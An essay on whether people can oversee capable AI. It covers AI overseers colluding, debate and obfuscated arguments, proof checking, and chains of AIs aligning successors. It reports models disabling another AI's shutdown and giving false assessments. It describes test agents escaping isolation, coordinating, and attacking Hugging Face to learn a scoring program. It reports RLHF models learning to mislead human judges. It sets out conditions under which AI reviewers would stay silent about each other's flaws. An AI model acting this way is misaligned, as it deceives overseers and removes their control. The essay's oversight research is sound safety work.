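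Two copies of one model come closer to meeting the conditions than two different models. If both receive nearly the same instructions, each can guess what the other will do by considering what it would do itself, much as Tennenholtz's program recognises its twin. The guess could be wrong, because language models choose their words partly at random, and one copy might report a flaw that the other would have concealed. Still, the risk of silent agreement is a reason not to use a copy of an AI as its overseer. A copy is also the overseer most likely to share the AI's errors without any intent to collude.

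### Drexler's conditions

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in "Applying superintelligence without collusion" (2022) that whether AIs collude depends on circumstances, many of which developers control. Collusion here means that AIs set to check each other instead act together against that purpose. If very capable AIs always colluded, using some of them to check others would be pointless.

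He proposed using many diverse AIs, giving each a narrow task and no shared memory, and rewarding those that expose others. An AI trying to collude would have to find partners among systems it had little information about. It would risk approaching one that reported it, and it couldn't build trust over time. People wouldn't have to trust any single AI, because a few honest answers could expose the dishonest ones.

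A simple game shows the effect of these conditions. Two AIs review each other's work, and each finds a serious flaw. If an AI reports the flaw, it gains 1 and its rival loses 1. If both stay silent, each gains V, which stands for whatever the two could achieve together if people didn't find out. The first number in each cell below is the first AI's payoff.

| | Second AI reports | Second AI stays silent |
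|---|---|---|
| First AI reports | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| First AI stays silent | −1, 1 | V, V |

If V is 0, each AI does better by reporting, whatever the other does, so both report and people learn about both flaws. This remains true as long as V is below 1, even though both AIs would then prefer that neither reported.

Once V is greater than 1, mutual silence is also an equilibrium. An AI that expects its rival to stay silent gets V by doing the same and only 1 by reporting. Mutual reporting is still an equilibrium, because an AI that stays silent while its rival reports gets −1. Each AI then has to guess what the other will do. If p is the chance that the rival stays silent, silence yields an average of pV − (1 − p) and reporting yields p, so silence is better when p is greater than 1/V. An AI has to be more than 50% sure that its rival will stay silent if V is 2, but only more than 10% sure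 if V is 10.

People set the reward for reporting, but what an AI gains by keeping quiet depends on what it wants. Two AIs that care only about their score in this contest gain nothing by keeping quiet, but two that both want less supervision do, even if they would use their freedom for different ends. For example, some people fear that the AIs running two hostile countries' armed forces could both be misaligned and help each other disempower both governments. Giving two AIs opposite rewards therefore isn't enough to stop them from cooperating, because they may share an aim they value more than the reward.

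Punishing an AI more harshly for its flaws makes no difference in this game, because an AI is punished if its rival reports it, whether or not it reports the rival. The penalty would affect its choice if developers forgave any AI that reported its rival, much as competition authorities offer leniency to a company that confesses to a cartel. With V at 2, an AI would then stay silent only if it were more than 67% sure that its rival would too.

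Adding more AIs can also make reporting the better choice. Suppose V is still 2, with no leniency, and the AIs get it only if none of them reports. Each AI thinks that each of the others has a 90% chance of staying silent, independently of the rest. With six others, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 53%, so staying silent is still the better choice. With seven, the chance falls to about 48%, and reporting becomes better. But if the others are all copies that will decide alike, the chance stays at 90% however many there are. This is the best argument for Drexler's insistence that the AIs differ.

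Even when V is small, two AIs that remember each other's actions can gain more by staying silent than by reporting. Suppose V is 0.2 and the same two AIs meet repeatedly. Each stays silent until the other reports it, then always reports. An AI that reports first gains 1 once and nothing afterwards, so staying silent is worth more if it expects more than five meetings. But the threat of retaliation works only if each AI can remember what the other did. Without that memory, neither has this reason to stay silent.

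Developers could also plant flaws themselves. Suppose one flaw in ten is planted, V is 2, and an AI is certain that its rival will stay silent. Staying silent about every flaw yields 1.8 on average, minus a tenth of the penalty for ignoring a planted flaw. Reporting every flaw yields 1, so any penalty above 8 makes reporting the better choice, as long as the AI can't tell planted flaws from real ones. If V is 1,000, the penalty has to exceed 8,990, and people may have no way to make an AI lose that much.

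*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the same limit with a story. A few children nominally govern a city of sociopaths, who start out split into warring factions. The children have a chest of treasure and pay any sociopath who informs on the others. This probably stops working once the sociopaths can take the chest. In the game, V then includes the whole reward fund as well as whatever else the AIs want.

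The story is persuasive about AIs that can already overpower people together, but less so about how they would reach that point, since the first sociopaths to plan the theft would have to trust partners who could collect a reward for exposing them. Drexler's conditions are meant to make that early stage as risky as possible for the plotters. The conditions have drawbacks for companies, which want agents that remember past work, take on broad projects and share what they learn. Running a thousand copies of one good model is also cheaper than building many different ones, and a company afraid of losing to its competitors might let its AIs carry on even when its staff no longer understand what the AIs are doing together.

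### Rivals that learned to keep prices high

The threat in the repeated game has also appeared in an experiment. In "Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program was designed to maximise its own profit and could communicate only through the prices it set. The programs learned by trial and error to charge more than competing firms would. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to higher prices.

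These programs were far simpler than a language model and knew nothing about each other's code, but they had opposed interests in each round, met many times, and could see the previous round's prices. The experiment shows that rivals can learn to hold back from competing without anyone intending it. It also supports Drexler's advice on memory, because a program that couldn't see its rival's last price couldn't punish a price cut. Price-setting is an easy case for collusion, though, since both sides profit directly from high prices. To collude, two AI reviewers would need a similar gain from each other's silence.

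### Models that protect other models

In "Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models" (2026), Potter, Crispino and colleagues tested whether seven language models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, would protect other AIs from shutdown. Each model did simulated office jobs in which doing the work properly could lead to another AI's shutdown. Some of the jobs required the model to assess the other AI's performance. The model had information about its past dealings with the other AI, but nobody asked it to protect that AI.

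Some models gave false answers that favoured the other AI, and some interfered with the shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown 15% of the time when the other AI had been uncooperative, and almost always when it had been cooperative. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly. It called shutting down another agent unethical and sometimes tried to talk the user out of it.

This matters for AI oversight because a false assessment misleads the person reading it, even if the models were only imitating human stories about loyalty and had no lasting wish to protect other AIs. An open objection is much less harmful, since the user knows about it and can overrule it.

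The difference between cooperative and uncooperative partners suggests that a shared history makes a model more protective. If so, developers can assign it to review AIs it has never dealt with and withhold any account of earlier dealings. This might reduce the problem without removing it, however, because even the uncooperative partner got some protection.

The study doesn't show how much, if at all, the models' behaviour would have changed if they had stood to gain by exposing the other AI. In the reporting game, with a reward of 0, even the slightest preference for the other AI's survival makes silence worthwhile.

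### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring program worked, more than stealing the answers.

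The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Wentworth had worried about errors that nobody notices, and here the victim disclosed the attack before the developer had traced it to its own systems. The error was still recoverable in that OpenAI could contain the agents afterwards.

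This is weak evidence that AI overseers would collude. The agents came from one developer and had the same task, so information about the scoring program was useful to all of them. They weren't there to check each other, and none was competing for a reward for exposing the rest. An agent that kept quiet gave up nothing, whereas in the reporting game it gives up 1. People who share a goal and can talk to each other usually cooperate too, but we can't infer much from that about whether they would cooperate if each could earn money by informing on the others. The roughly 500 agents that didn't join aren't good evidence for Drexler's view either, because staying out of an attack is different from reporting it.

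The incident is much stronger evidence about isolation, which Drexler's plan partly depends on. OpenAI tried to keep the agents apart and failed, and the agents used the opening on a very large scale. Developers who rely on AIs having no contact with each other therefore need to test whether that is true. The agents also coordinated by sending ordinary messages, without any proofs about each other's code. This kind of collusion takes much less ability than Yudkowsky's example requires, but it is also easier to catch because it leaves messages that people can look for, unlike an agreement that two AIs reach by reasoning separately.

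A better test of rivalry would have AIs from different companies review each other's work, with sabotage planted in some of it, and reward them for each act of sabotage they exposed. Researchers could then vary what the AIs gain by staying silent and see when the reports stop. They could offer a higher score or protection from shutdown, but they couldn't safely offer real freedom from human control, the gain Yudkowsky expects to matter most.

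## Whether people can tell good AI help from bad

An AI that is willing to expose a rival's mistake still has to find it, and a person then has to recognise it as a mistake. In 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues had people debate physics questions under rules meant for AIs. They found that debaters defending wrong answers could build long arguments containing a false step that even an honest, well-informed opponent couldn't find. The researchers called these obfuscated arguments.

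### A flaw that nobody can find

In the simplest example, x is the product of two secret primes, each about 300 digits long. A computer can quickly show that x isn't prime without finding either of them. One test uses the fact that if p is an odd prime, 2^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For 15, 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so we know 15 isn't prime without using its factors, 3 and 5. Better versions of the test work on enormous numbers, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors of a number like x.

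Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into 100 ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. She is wrong about exactly one range. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that she is wrong, but he would have to factor x to know which range to challenge. If he guesses, he has one chance in 100 of being right, and Alice then splits that range into 100 smaller ones. His chance of guessing correctly three rounds in a row is one in a million.

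In the earlier debate about counting primes, Bob could always pick the half where Alice's count was wrong, because the theorem assumed that debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is.

Bob can solve the problem in this example by explaining the test. Leike wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that people can learn how such tests work and accept the result as evidence. An AI with only a hunch has no such test to explain. If people follow Leike's rule and discard its work, they may have to do the task themselves or run a slower program that they understand.

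The rule is easy to apply when evidence is obviously missing, but an obfuscated argument seems to contain plenty of it. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, a judge has time to check 50, and a single false step would ruin the conclusion. If Alice has included one false step, the judge has a 5% chance of finding it. The other 95% of the time, he can't tell her argument from an honest one of the same length. He can protect himself by rejecting both, but then he loses the honest argument.

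The debaters also can't always write out everything for a person to read. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's computation may be short while the version that a person could follow is far too long for the AI to produce.

Some arguments are less fragile and still hold when a few steps are false. If a conclusion fails only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are false, then whenever it fails, a judge who checks 50 steps at random has a better than 99% chance of finding a false one. The main attempt to make debate work despite obfuscated arguments depends on this difference.

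### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she gets the direction right, and loses if she gets it wrong.

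In the example with x, Bob can say that x is almost certainly not prime and that each of the 100 ranges has a 99% chance of containing no factor. These estimates are consistent, because one range contains a factor and he can't tell which. Alice can't tell either, so whichever range she picks, Bob's estimate is probably off by only one percentage point. She gains almost nothing, and Bob no longer has to find the flaw to win.

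Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover in this game can expect a positive reward, whatever the estimator does, if she can answer all the smaller claims and her argument isn't too fragile. They also proved that for any prover, honest or not, some estimator can hold her average reward down to roughly what her correct answers earn, using only moderately more computing. Together, these results imply that if training settles into the right equilibrium, the prover answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is small if the assumptions hold for nearly all questions.

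The condition about fragility has an exact definition. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the argument concludes that most studies support it. Someone would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to change that conclusion, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being fatally flawed, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing, even if the flaws tend to occur together. A proof with ten essential steps has a ρ of 10.

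The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10.

In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover with only a fragile argument loses, so the method wrongly rejects some good work to avoid accepting bad work. Leike's rule is similar and has the same drawback. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

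The theorem is an advance on the 2018 result, but it doesn't come close to showing that debate will work in practice. It proves that a good estimator exists but doesn't provide a way to build one, because every step of the proof's construction requires the true answers. The bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. With ten claims, that factor is over a billion.

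A more serious limitation for AI oversight is that the guarantee is an average over many questions. A prover that lies on one question in 10,000 hardly changes its average, but that question might be how to train the next AI. The theorem also assumes that the person who judges the last claim gets it right. Yet people initially missed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper, even though nobody was trying to hide it. Three of the six authors later found and fixed the error.

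### How judges did in experiments

Researchers had tested several kinds of AI help by the end of 2024. The models they used are now far behind the best, so the success rates are out of date. The experiments are still useful because the AIs had different aims. Some tried to help, some were told to defend a wrong answer, and others learned to do whatever won approval.

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to help people find bugs in code. The training examples came from contractors, who inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described them. When the code contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's comments to those of human contractors 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they could filter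 out some of the mistakes of an assistant that wasn't trying to deceive them.

It is less clear whether the critic helped people reach the right verdict. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about his work at OpenAI, Leike (2024) described an experiment in which people had to recognise faulty programs without running them or writing tests. The experimenters had their own tests, so they knew which programs were faulty. People did better on average with the critic, but the difference could have been due to chance, and Leike summed up the result as "maybe".

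Debate did much better in "Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers" (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two AIs argued for different answers, one right and one wrong, to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Both could quote from the story, and a program marked the genuine quotations. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% with a debate. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which suggests that persuasive skill helped the side with the right answer more.

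These judges were missing information, though, and might have answered the questions easily if they had read the story. "On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs" (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also included mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see the whole question but was a weaker AI than the debaters. Judges reached better verdicts with debate than with a single AI adviser told to argue for an answer that might be right or wrong. But debate was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and results on the other tasks were mixed. This is discouraging for scalable oversight, which is meant for work that people can't judge even when they can see all of it.

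"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that was trained with a reward based on human approval, without being told to mislead anyone. People had three to ten minutes to check each answer. They judged more of the model's answers correct after the training, even though its accuracy had not improved. The share of wrong answers that they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and by 18 for programming problems. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators tried. The developers of the pharmacy software face the same danger. People might have caught more of the errors with more time, but they use AI help to save time.

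Leike's talk also covered an attempt to train models to write solutions that are easier to check. One model tried to solve school mathematics problems correctly, another tried to produce wrong solutions, and both tried to convince a small checking model. People then had 45 seconds to judge a solution. They became faster as the models' training went on, whereas training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to judge. "Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the paper on this experiment, reports that people also became more accurate at judging the honest model's solutions but less accurate at judging those of the model trained to mislead. A reader who doesn't know which kind of model wrote a solution can't assume it is correct because it is clearly written.

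"AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims" (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately people with strong existing opinions judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two AIs argue opposite sides or a single AI adviser. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% over the single adviser, with a gain of 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptics. One debater always had to argue for something false, so the study shows that people can resist a misleading AI when another AI answers it. But people could find other evidence about these public health claims, so the study hardly tested whether debate helps with questions beyond human ability.

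The 2026 experiments in which debaters had to defend assigned statements found that humans correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models do not. If this holds more widely, a company that replaces human judges with a weaker AI model to save time may lose much of the benefit of debate. The original debate proposal includes a model trained to predict human verdicts, which would need separate testing for the same reason.

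### Seven hundred proofs at once

A program that checks proofs is unaffected by how persuasively they are written. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such a version might contain errors.

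About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the proofs to be right or repairable. But he thought some would contain errors, possibly serious ones, and he worried about the majority that Lean hadn't checked.

Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing the proofs in some of them. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit by OpenAI with finding the wrong sign, while Infobae's account of the criticism credits outside experts.

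These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the collection, but we can't infer the total number of errors from what people found in a day. There is no evidence that the model was trying to mislead anyone, and human mathematicians also get signs wrong.

If Lean works properly, it would reject an invalid proof even if a model produced it to mislead people. Proof checking is the best example so far of AI help that people can check, because mathematicians can use a result that none of them could have proved.

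People still have to check that the formal theorem means what they think it means. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers. Lean will therefore accept a proof that a − b is never negative, which is false for ordinary subtraction. A misaligned model could exploit such conventions by proving a theorem that only resembles the one people wanted. The model may also be the one translating the theorem into formal language. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that, for ten earlier results announced in August, OpenAI used the same model to find the proofs and then formalize them. This is acceptable for the proof, because Lean checks it, but a person needs to read the theorem's formal statement.

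A valid proof can also come with a misleading account of its importance. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper on the August results told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent mathematical papers without proper credit. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade. Lean can't detect a missing citation, so only someone who knew the earlier work could have noticed.

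Checking proofs without Lean is slow, and few people can do it. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research problems from the First Proof challenge, whose creators already had solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, OpenAI thought at least five of its attempts were probably right. Experts had found a mistake in another attempt that OpenAI had been confident about, and several were still under review.

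The October collection was 70 times larger. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, one of which had a Lean proof. He said mathematicians would need time to accept the results. Another mathematician found just reading the list of summaries, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. The independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

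No one has published the total hours that experts have spent on these manuscripts. If each got the 12 hours that Leike estimated for a conference paper, reviewing them all would take about 8,700 hours, or more than four years of one person's working time. Many proofs would take far longer. In Leike's comparison, reviewing a paper took much less time than a human author needed to produce it. But the model needed only about three hours of computing per result, so it can produce manuscripts faster than people can review them.

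Machine checking eases this problem considerably. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find its proposed solution to a famous problem about the motion of fluids, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. If an AI can put most of its proofs into Lean, mathematicians can spend their time on what the theorems mean and why they matter.

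### Two papers that experts rejected

A proof checker can't verify most AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions of two papers that human researchers had written but not yet published. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables receives data unlike what it is used to. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model access, and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

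The agents did all the engineering without help. They fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had abandoned promising ideas after small tests and drawn broad negative conclusions. In the study of tables, the agent found that a few signals from inside the model didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

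Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the logs and code that the agents were trying to mislead anyone. The agents even gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misrepresented a result. Each time, the main agent, which had been told to double-check the helpers' work, found the problem before the final draft. This is a small success for AI oversight of AI. The main agent could examine the experiments that the claims were about, and the helpers' failures didn't stop it from noticing the problems.

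AI reviewers did less well on the papers as a whole. They raised many of the same objections as the human experts but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. An outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

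Both human reviewers were confident in their verdicts, and they were better at telling which faults were fatal. But they had spent months on the same questions, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. If AIs start to do research that no person has attempted, nobody will have that preparation. The experiment also didn't test whether experts could recognise a good AI paper or find sabotage in one that looked good.

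Even so, Kirgis and colleagues write that grading in such depth takes experts days, which is why they could study only two papers. If a review takes two working days, an expert who did nothing else could review about 125 papers a year. An agent that finishes a paper every six days writes about 60 a year, so two agents would be enough to keep the expert busy. If their papers were as poor as these two, most of the expert's time would be wasted.

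The sample is tiny, and other agents may do better. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but the researchers hadn't yet tested the strongest models. Several members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledged that this could have affected the study. Better papers would save reviewers from wasting time on obvious failures, but would also be harder to review because the remaining faults would be less obvious.

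### What people can check now, and a test worth running

People can already check AI help without trusting the AI or being as capable as it is, provided the help includes something decisive that is easy to test. If an AI reports that two drug orders will cause an overdose, a programmer can enter them and see whether they do. A mathematician can read a formal theorem and have Lean check the proof.

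Experts who know the subject well and have days to spend can also recognise poor research by an AI that makes honest mistakes. On present evidence, people can't reliably check a claim that a large program has no more bugs, or a long informal argument in which every step matters. If they use an AI critic to check these, Wentworth's objection applies again.

The hardest case for Leike's position is a model that is both more capable than its judge and trying to mislead it. The experiments above come close to this case but don't fully test it. Khan and colleagues' debaters had a story that the judge couldn't see, but the questions weren't beyond the judge's ability. The model that tried to write wrong solutions worked on school mathematics, which most adults could check with enough time. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were honest and did worse research than their judges.

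A test of whether people can tell good AI help from bad is hard to design because someone has to know the right answers. Leike said in his talk that researchers can pay better experts to supply them, but that this stops working once no expert is good enough. They can also plant flaws, though it is hard to make these resemble natural ones. He favoured training models to introduce flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible.

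Lean now offers a way to do this in mathematics without relying on a better expert. Researchers could slightly alter some theorems that a model has proved in Lean and keep only the altered versions that can be proved false in Lean. They would then train a model to write convincing ordinary-language proofs of both the true and the false statements, and reward it whenever a mathematician accepts a proof of a false statement. The mathematicians would know the field but couldn't prove the theorems themselves in the time available, and they wouldn't see the Lean versions. Some would work alone, and others would have an AI critic, either a different model or a copy of the one that wrote the proofs.

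The test includes true theorems because a judge could otherwise succeed by rejecting everything. Researchers would record how many false proofs the judges accepted, how many true ones they rejected, and how long they took. They would also need to repeat the measurements as the misleading model learned, since people might do well at first and then get steadily worse.

Researchers would need about 200 false proofs in each group to distinguish reliably between judges who accept 20% of false proofs and judges who accept 10%. If each group also judged 200 true proofs, and each proof took 12 hours, the two groups would need 9,600 hours in total. A smaller study could use shorter proofs, but it would then be closer to the school mathematics that people could already check.

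If judges with a critic kept rejecting the false proofs while accepting most of the true ones, that would be evidence that checkable assistance can work against a more capable opponent. If they accepted more and more false proofs as the model trained, Leike's rule of discarding what people can't rigorously evaluate would be of little use, because people would mistakenly believe they had done so.

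## Whether each AI can be trusted to align the next

Even if people can't reliably judge an AI more capable than they are, they might be able to judge one about as capable. That AI could align a slightly more capable successor, which would align the next, and so on until the latest AI is far more capable than any person. In his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike said OpenAI wanted to align a system roughly as smart as the smartest alignment researchers, not a vastly smarter one.

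OpenAI disbanded Leike's team in May 2024, after he and Sutskever left, but the idea persisted. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the most capable models already help develop their successors.

### An AI that people can judge as a peer

Leike thought people would have some advantages over the first AI researcher. They could look inside it, alter it, erase its memory, and check whether its answers were consistent across situations. He also wanted developers to keep the methods they use to train an AI separate from those they use to check whether the training worked.

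Suppose developers have twenty tests for deception, use fifteen in training and hold back five. If the AI fails one of the five and they adjust the training until it passes, all twenty have become part of the training. Keeping the held-back tests separate from training is harder in a chain of AIs, because an AI that helps to design its successor's training may know the tests that were used on it. The developers therefore need new tests at every step.

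A commenter on *Godzilla Strategies* argued that aligning an AI of roughly human level would be much easier than aligning one far above it. Once aligned, the AI could do research or help train its successors, and people could run experiments on a system much closer to the dangerous ones than anything they have now. Those experiments are a partial answer to Wentworth's point that developers with a better way to detect misalignment in the child would already have used it on the parent, because developers might discover that better way by studying the parent. The commenter granted that the plan seemed fragile, because it could fail if any of the human-level AIs was misaligned or if the later training went wrong.

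Critics of OpenAI's plan objected that an AI able to do alignment research as well as people could also do most other research, including the kind that makes AIs more capable. They also doubted that "human level" was a definite stage. Leike himself pointed out that GPT-4 spoke more languages than any person but couldn't do arithmetic properly. An AI doing research might similarly match human experts at designing experiments but far exceed them at making weak results sound convincing. People then couldn't judge its results as they would a peer's.

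### What it is worth to stop in time

The commenter who proposed a chain of Tokyo policemen claimed only that the chain could stop safely if an officer admitted he didn't know how to go on. The commenter offered no opinion on whether people could get the first policeman right or whether each could train the next. If each level is 99% reliable, the hundred-level chain that Wentworth mocked holds only 37% of the time, but that figure rises a great deal if someone catches most of the failures.

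Suppose one successor in a hundred is misaligned, and the AI or the people in charge catch nine in ten of those before the next step. The outcome then depends on whether people give up the first time they have to stop, or fix the problem and continue.

| | All 100 steps succeed | People stop the chain | A misaligned AI gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody catches anything | 37% | 0% | 63% |
| People stop for good at the first halt | 37% | 57% | 6% |
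| People repair the problem and carry on | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The commenter's officer therefore makes the chain much safer, even though he doesn't make any single step more reliable. A company that stops for good has only a 6% chance of ending up with a misaligned AI, but it will probably never get the superintelligence it wanted. A company that carries on has about a 90% chance of completing all hundred steps without a misaligned AI going undetected.

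These figures assume that people act on every warning. If managers ignore half the warnings because a release date is near, the 90% falls to about 57%. The figures also assume that the ability to catch a misaligned successor stays the same along the chain, but it may decline as the AIs move further beyond what people understand. If the share of misaligned successors caught falls steadily from 100% at the first step to zero at the last, the chance of completing the chain safely is about 60%.

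The steps are probably not independent, which could help or hurt. Suppose every AI uses the same training method, which has a 1% chance of being unsound and otherwise always works. There is then a 99% chance that all hundred steps succeed, because the developers take the risk only once. But a method might work until the AIs become able to recognise tests, and fail at every step from then on. Fifty successes would make people confident, even though those successes would be weak evidence that the fifty-first step will succeed.

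Interlinked chains might survive a broken link, but within a single chain a misaligned AI may do more harm than an ordinary broken link would. Even if it can't overpower anyone, it could train its successor to share its aims. That more capable AI could then pursue them, and the AIs running later checks may share them too.

People who expect the plan to work have a good argument that each step is easier than it looks. A successor can do very little when its training begins, so its predecessor is more capable for most of the process and can shape the successor's values early. But this helps only if those values survive later training, which rewards success on long, difficult tasks and may favour an AI that gathers resources or avoids interruption.

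### The client who wants seven perpendicular lines

Even an honest AI doing alignment research could be of little use to people who don't know what to ask for. Wentworth made this argument in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (March 2023), starting from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert spends a minute explaining that nobody can do this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

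Wentworth expects people to be the client. In his example, a language model proposes a plan, and someone asks it whether people will be happy with the results. The model produces the sort of text that would usually follow such a question on the internet. A colleague examines the model's internals and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Their boss decides they can trust the answer, although it has nothing to do with whether the plan is good.

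Wentworth thought at least 30% of the people who want to hand alignment to AI would spot this mistake, and he expected real mistakes to be subtler. A check for deception that works perfectly can still leave people with a bad plan, and they can't improve it by trial and error if they don't realise anything has gone wrong.

A better interface could prevent some of these mistakes. Wentworth recalled an aircraft whose flap and landing-gear levers were identical and sat side by side, so pilots sometimes raised the wheels while landing. Putting a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever solved the problem, but only because the designers knew which mistake to prevent. He therefore mainly advised anyone hoping to hand alignment research to AI to learn more about alignment first. He thought even partial understanding would help, since a boss who had considered failures other than deception would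 be somewhat more likely to notice the error.

A reviewer of the essay replied that people can understand ideas they couldn't have invented, so an imperfect client can still gain something from an expert. But the reviewer thought this could plausibly work only if developers moved one step at a time, considered the AI's proposals at length, and had strong protection against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build. The reviewer could easily imagine a reckless company asking its own AI about alignment and carrying out the reckless plan it suggested.

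A chain of AIs partly solves the client's problem, because people are the client only for the first AI, which then becomes the client for the second. The first AI may understand the second's work far better than any person would, since it is nearly as capable as the second and can spend much more time on the work. But if people started with a mistaken idea of what an aligned AI would be like, the first AI might adopt it, and each later AI would then carefully check its successor against that same mistaken idea.

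### Too weak to help or too strong to trust

In the August 2022 conversation about research assistants, Wentworth guessed that people might fall short of solving alignment by more than a factor of ten. If so, AIs that did nine tenths of the work wouldn't help enough, because they would only speed it up tenfold. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust with it.

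How much AI assistants speed up alignment research also matters less than how much they speed it up relative to work on more capable AIs. Suppose that, at the present rate, the alignment research people need would take 30 more years and dangerous AI is 10 years away. If assistants make both kinds of research ten times faster, the alignment research will take three years, but dangerous AI will arrive in one. People will finish in time only if alignment research speeds up at least three times as much as the work on more capable AIs, or if developers hold that work back.

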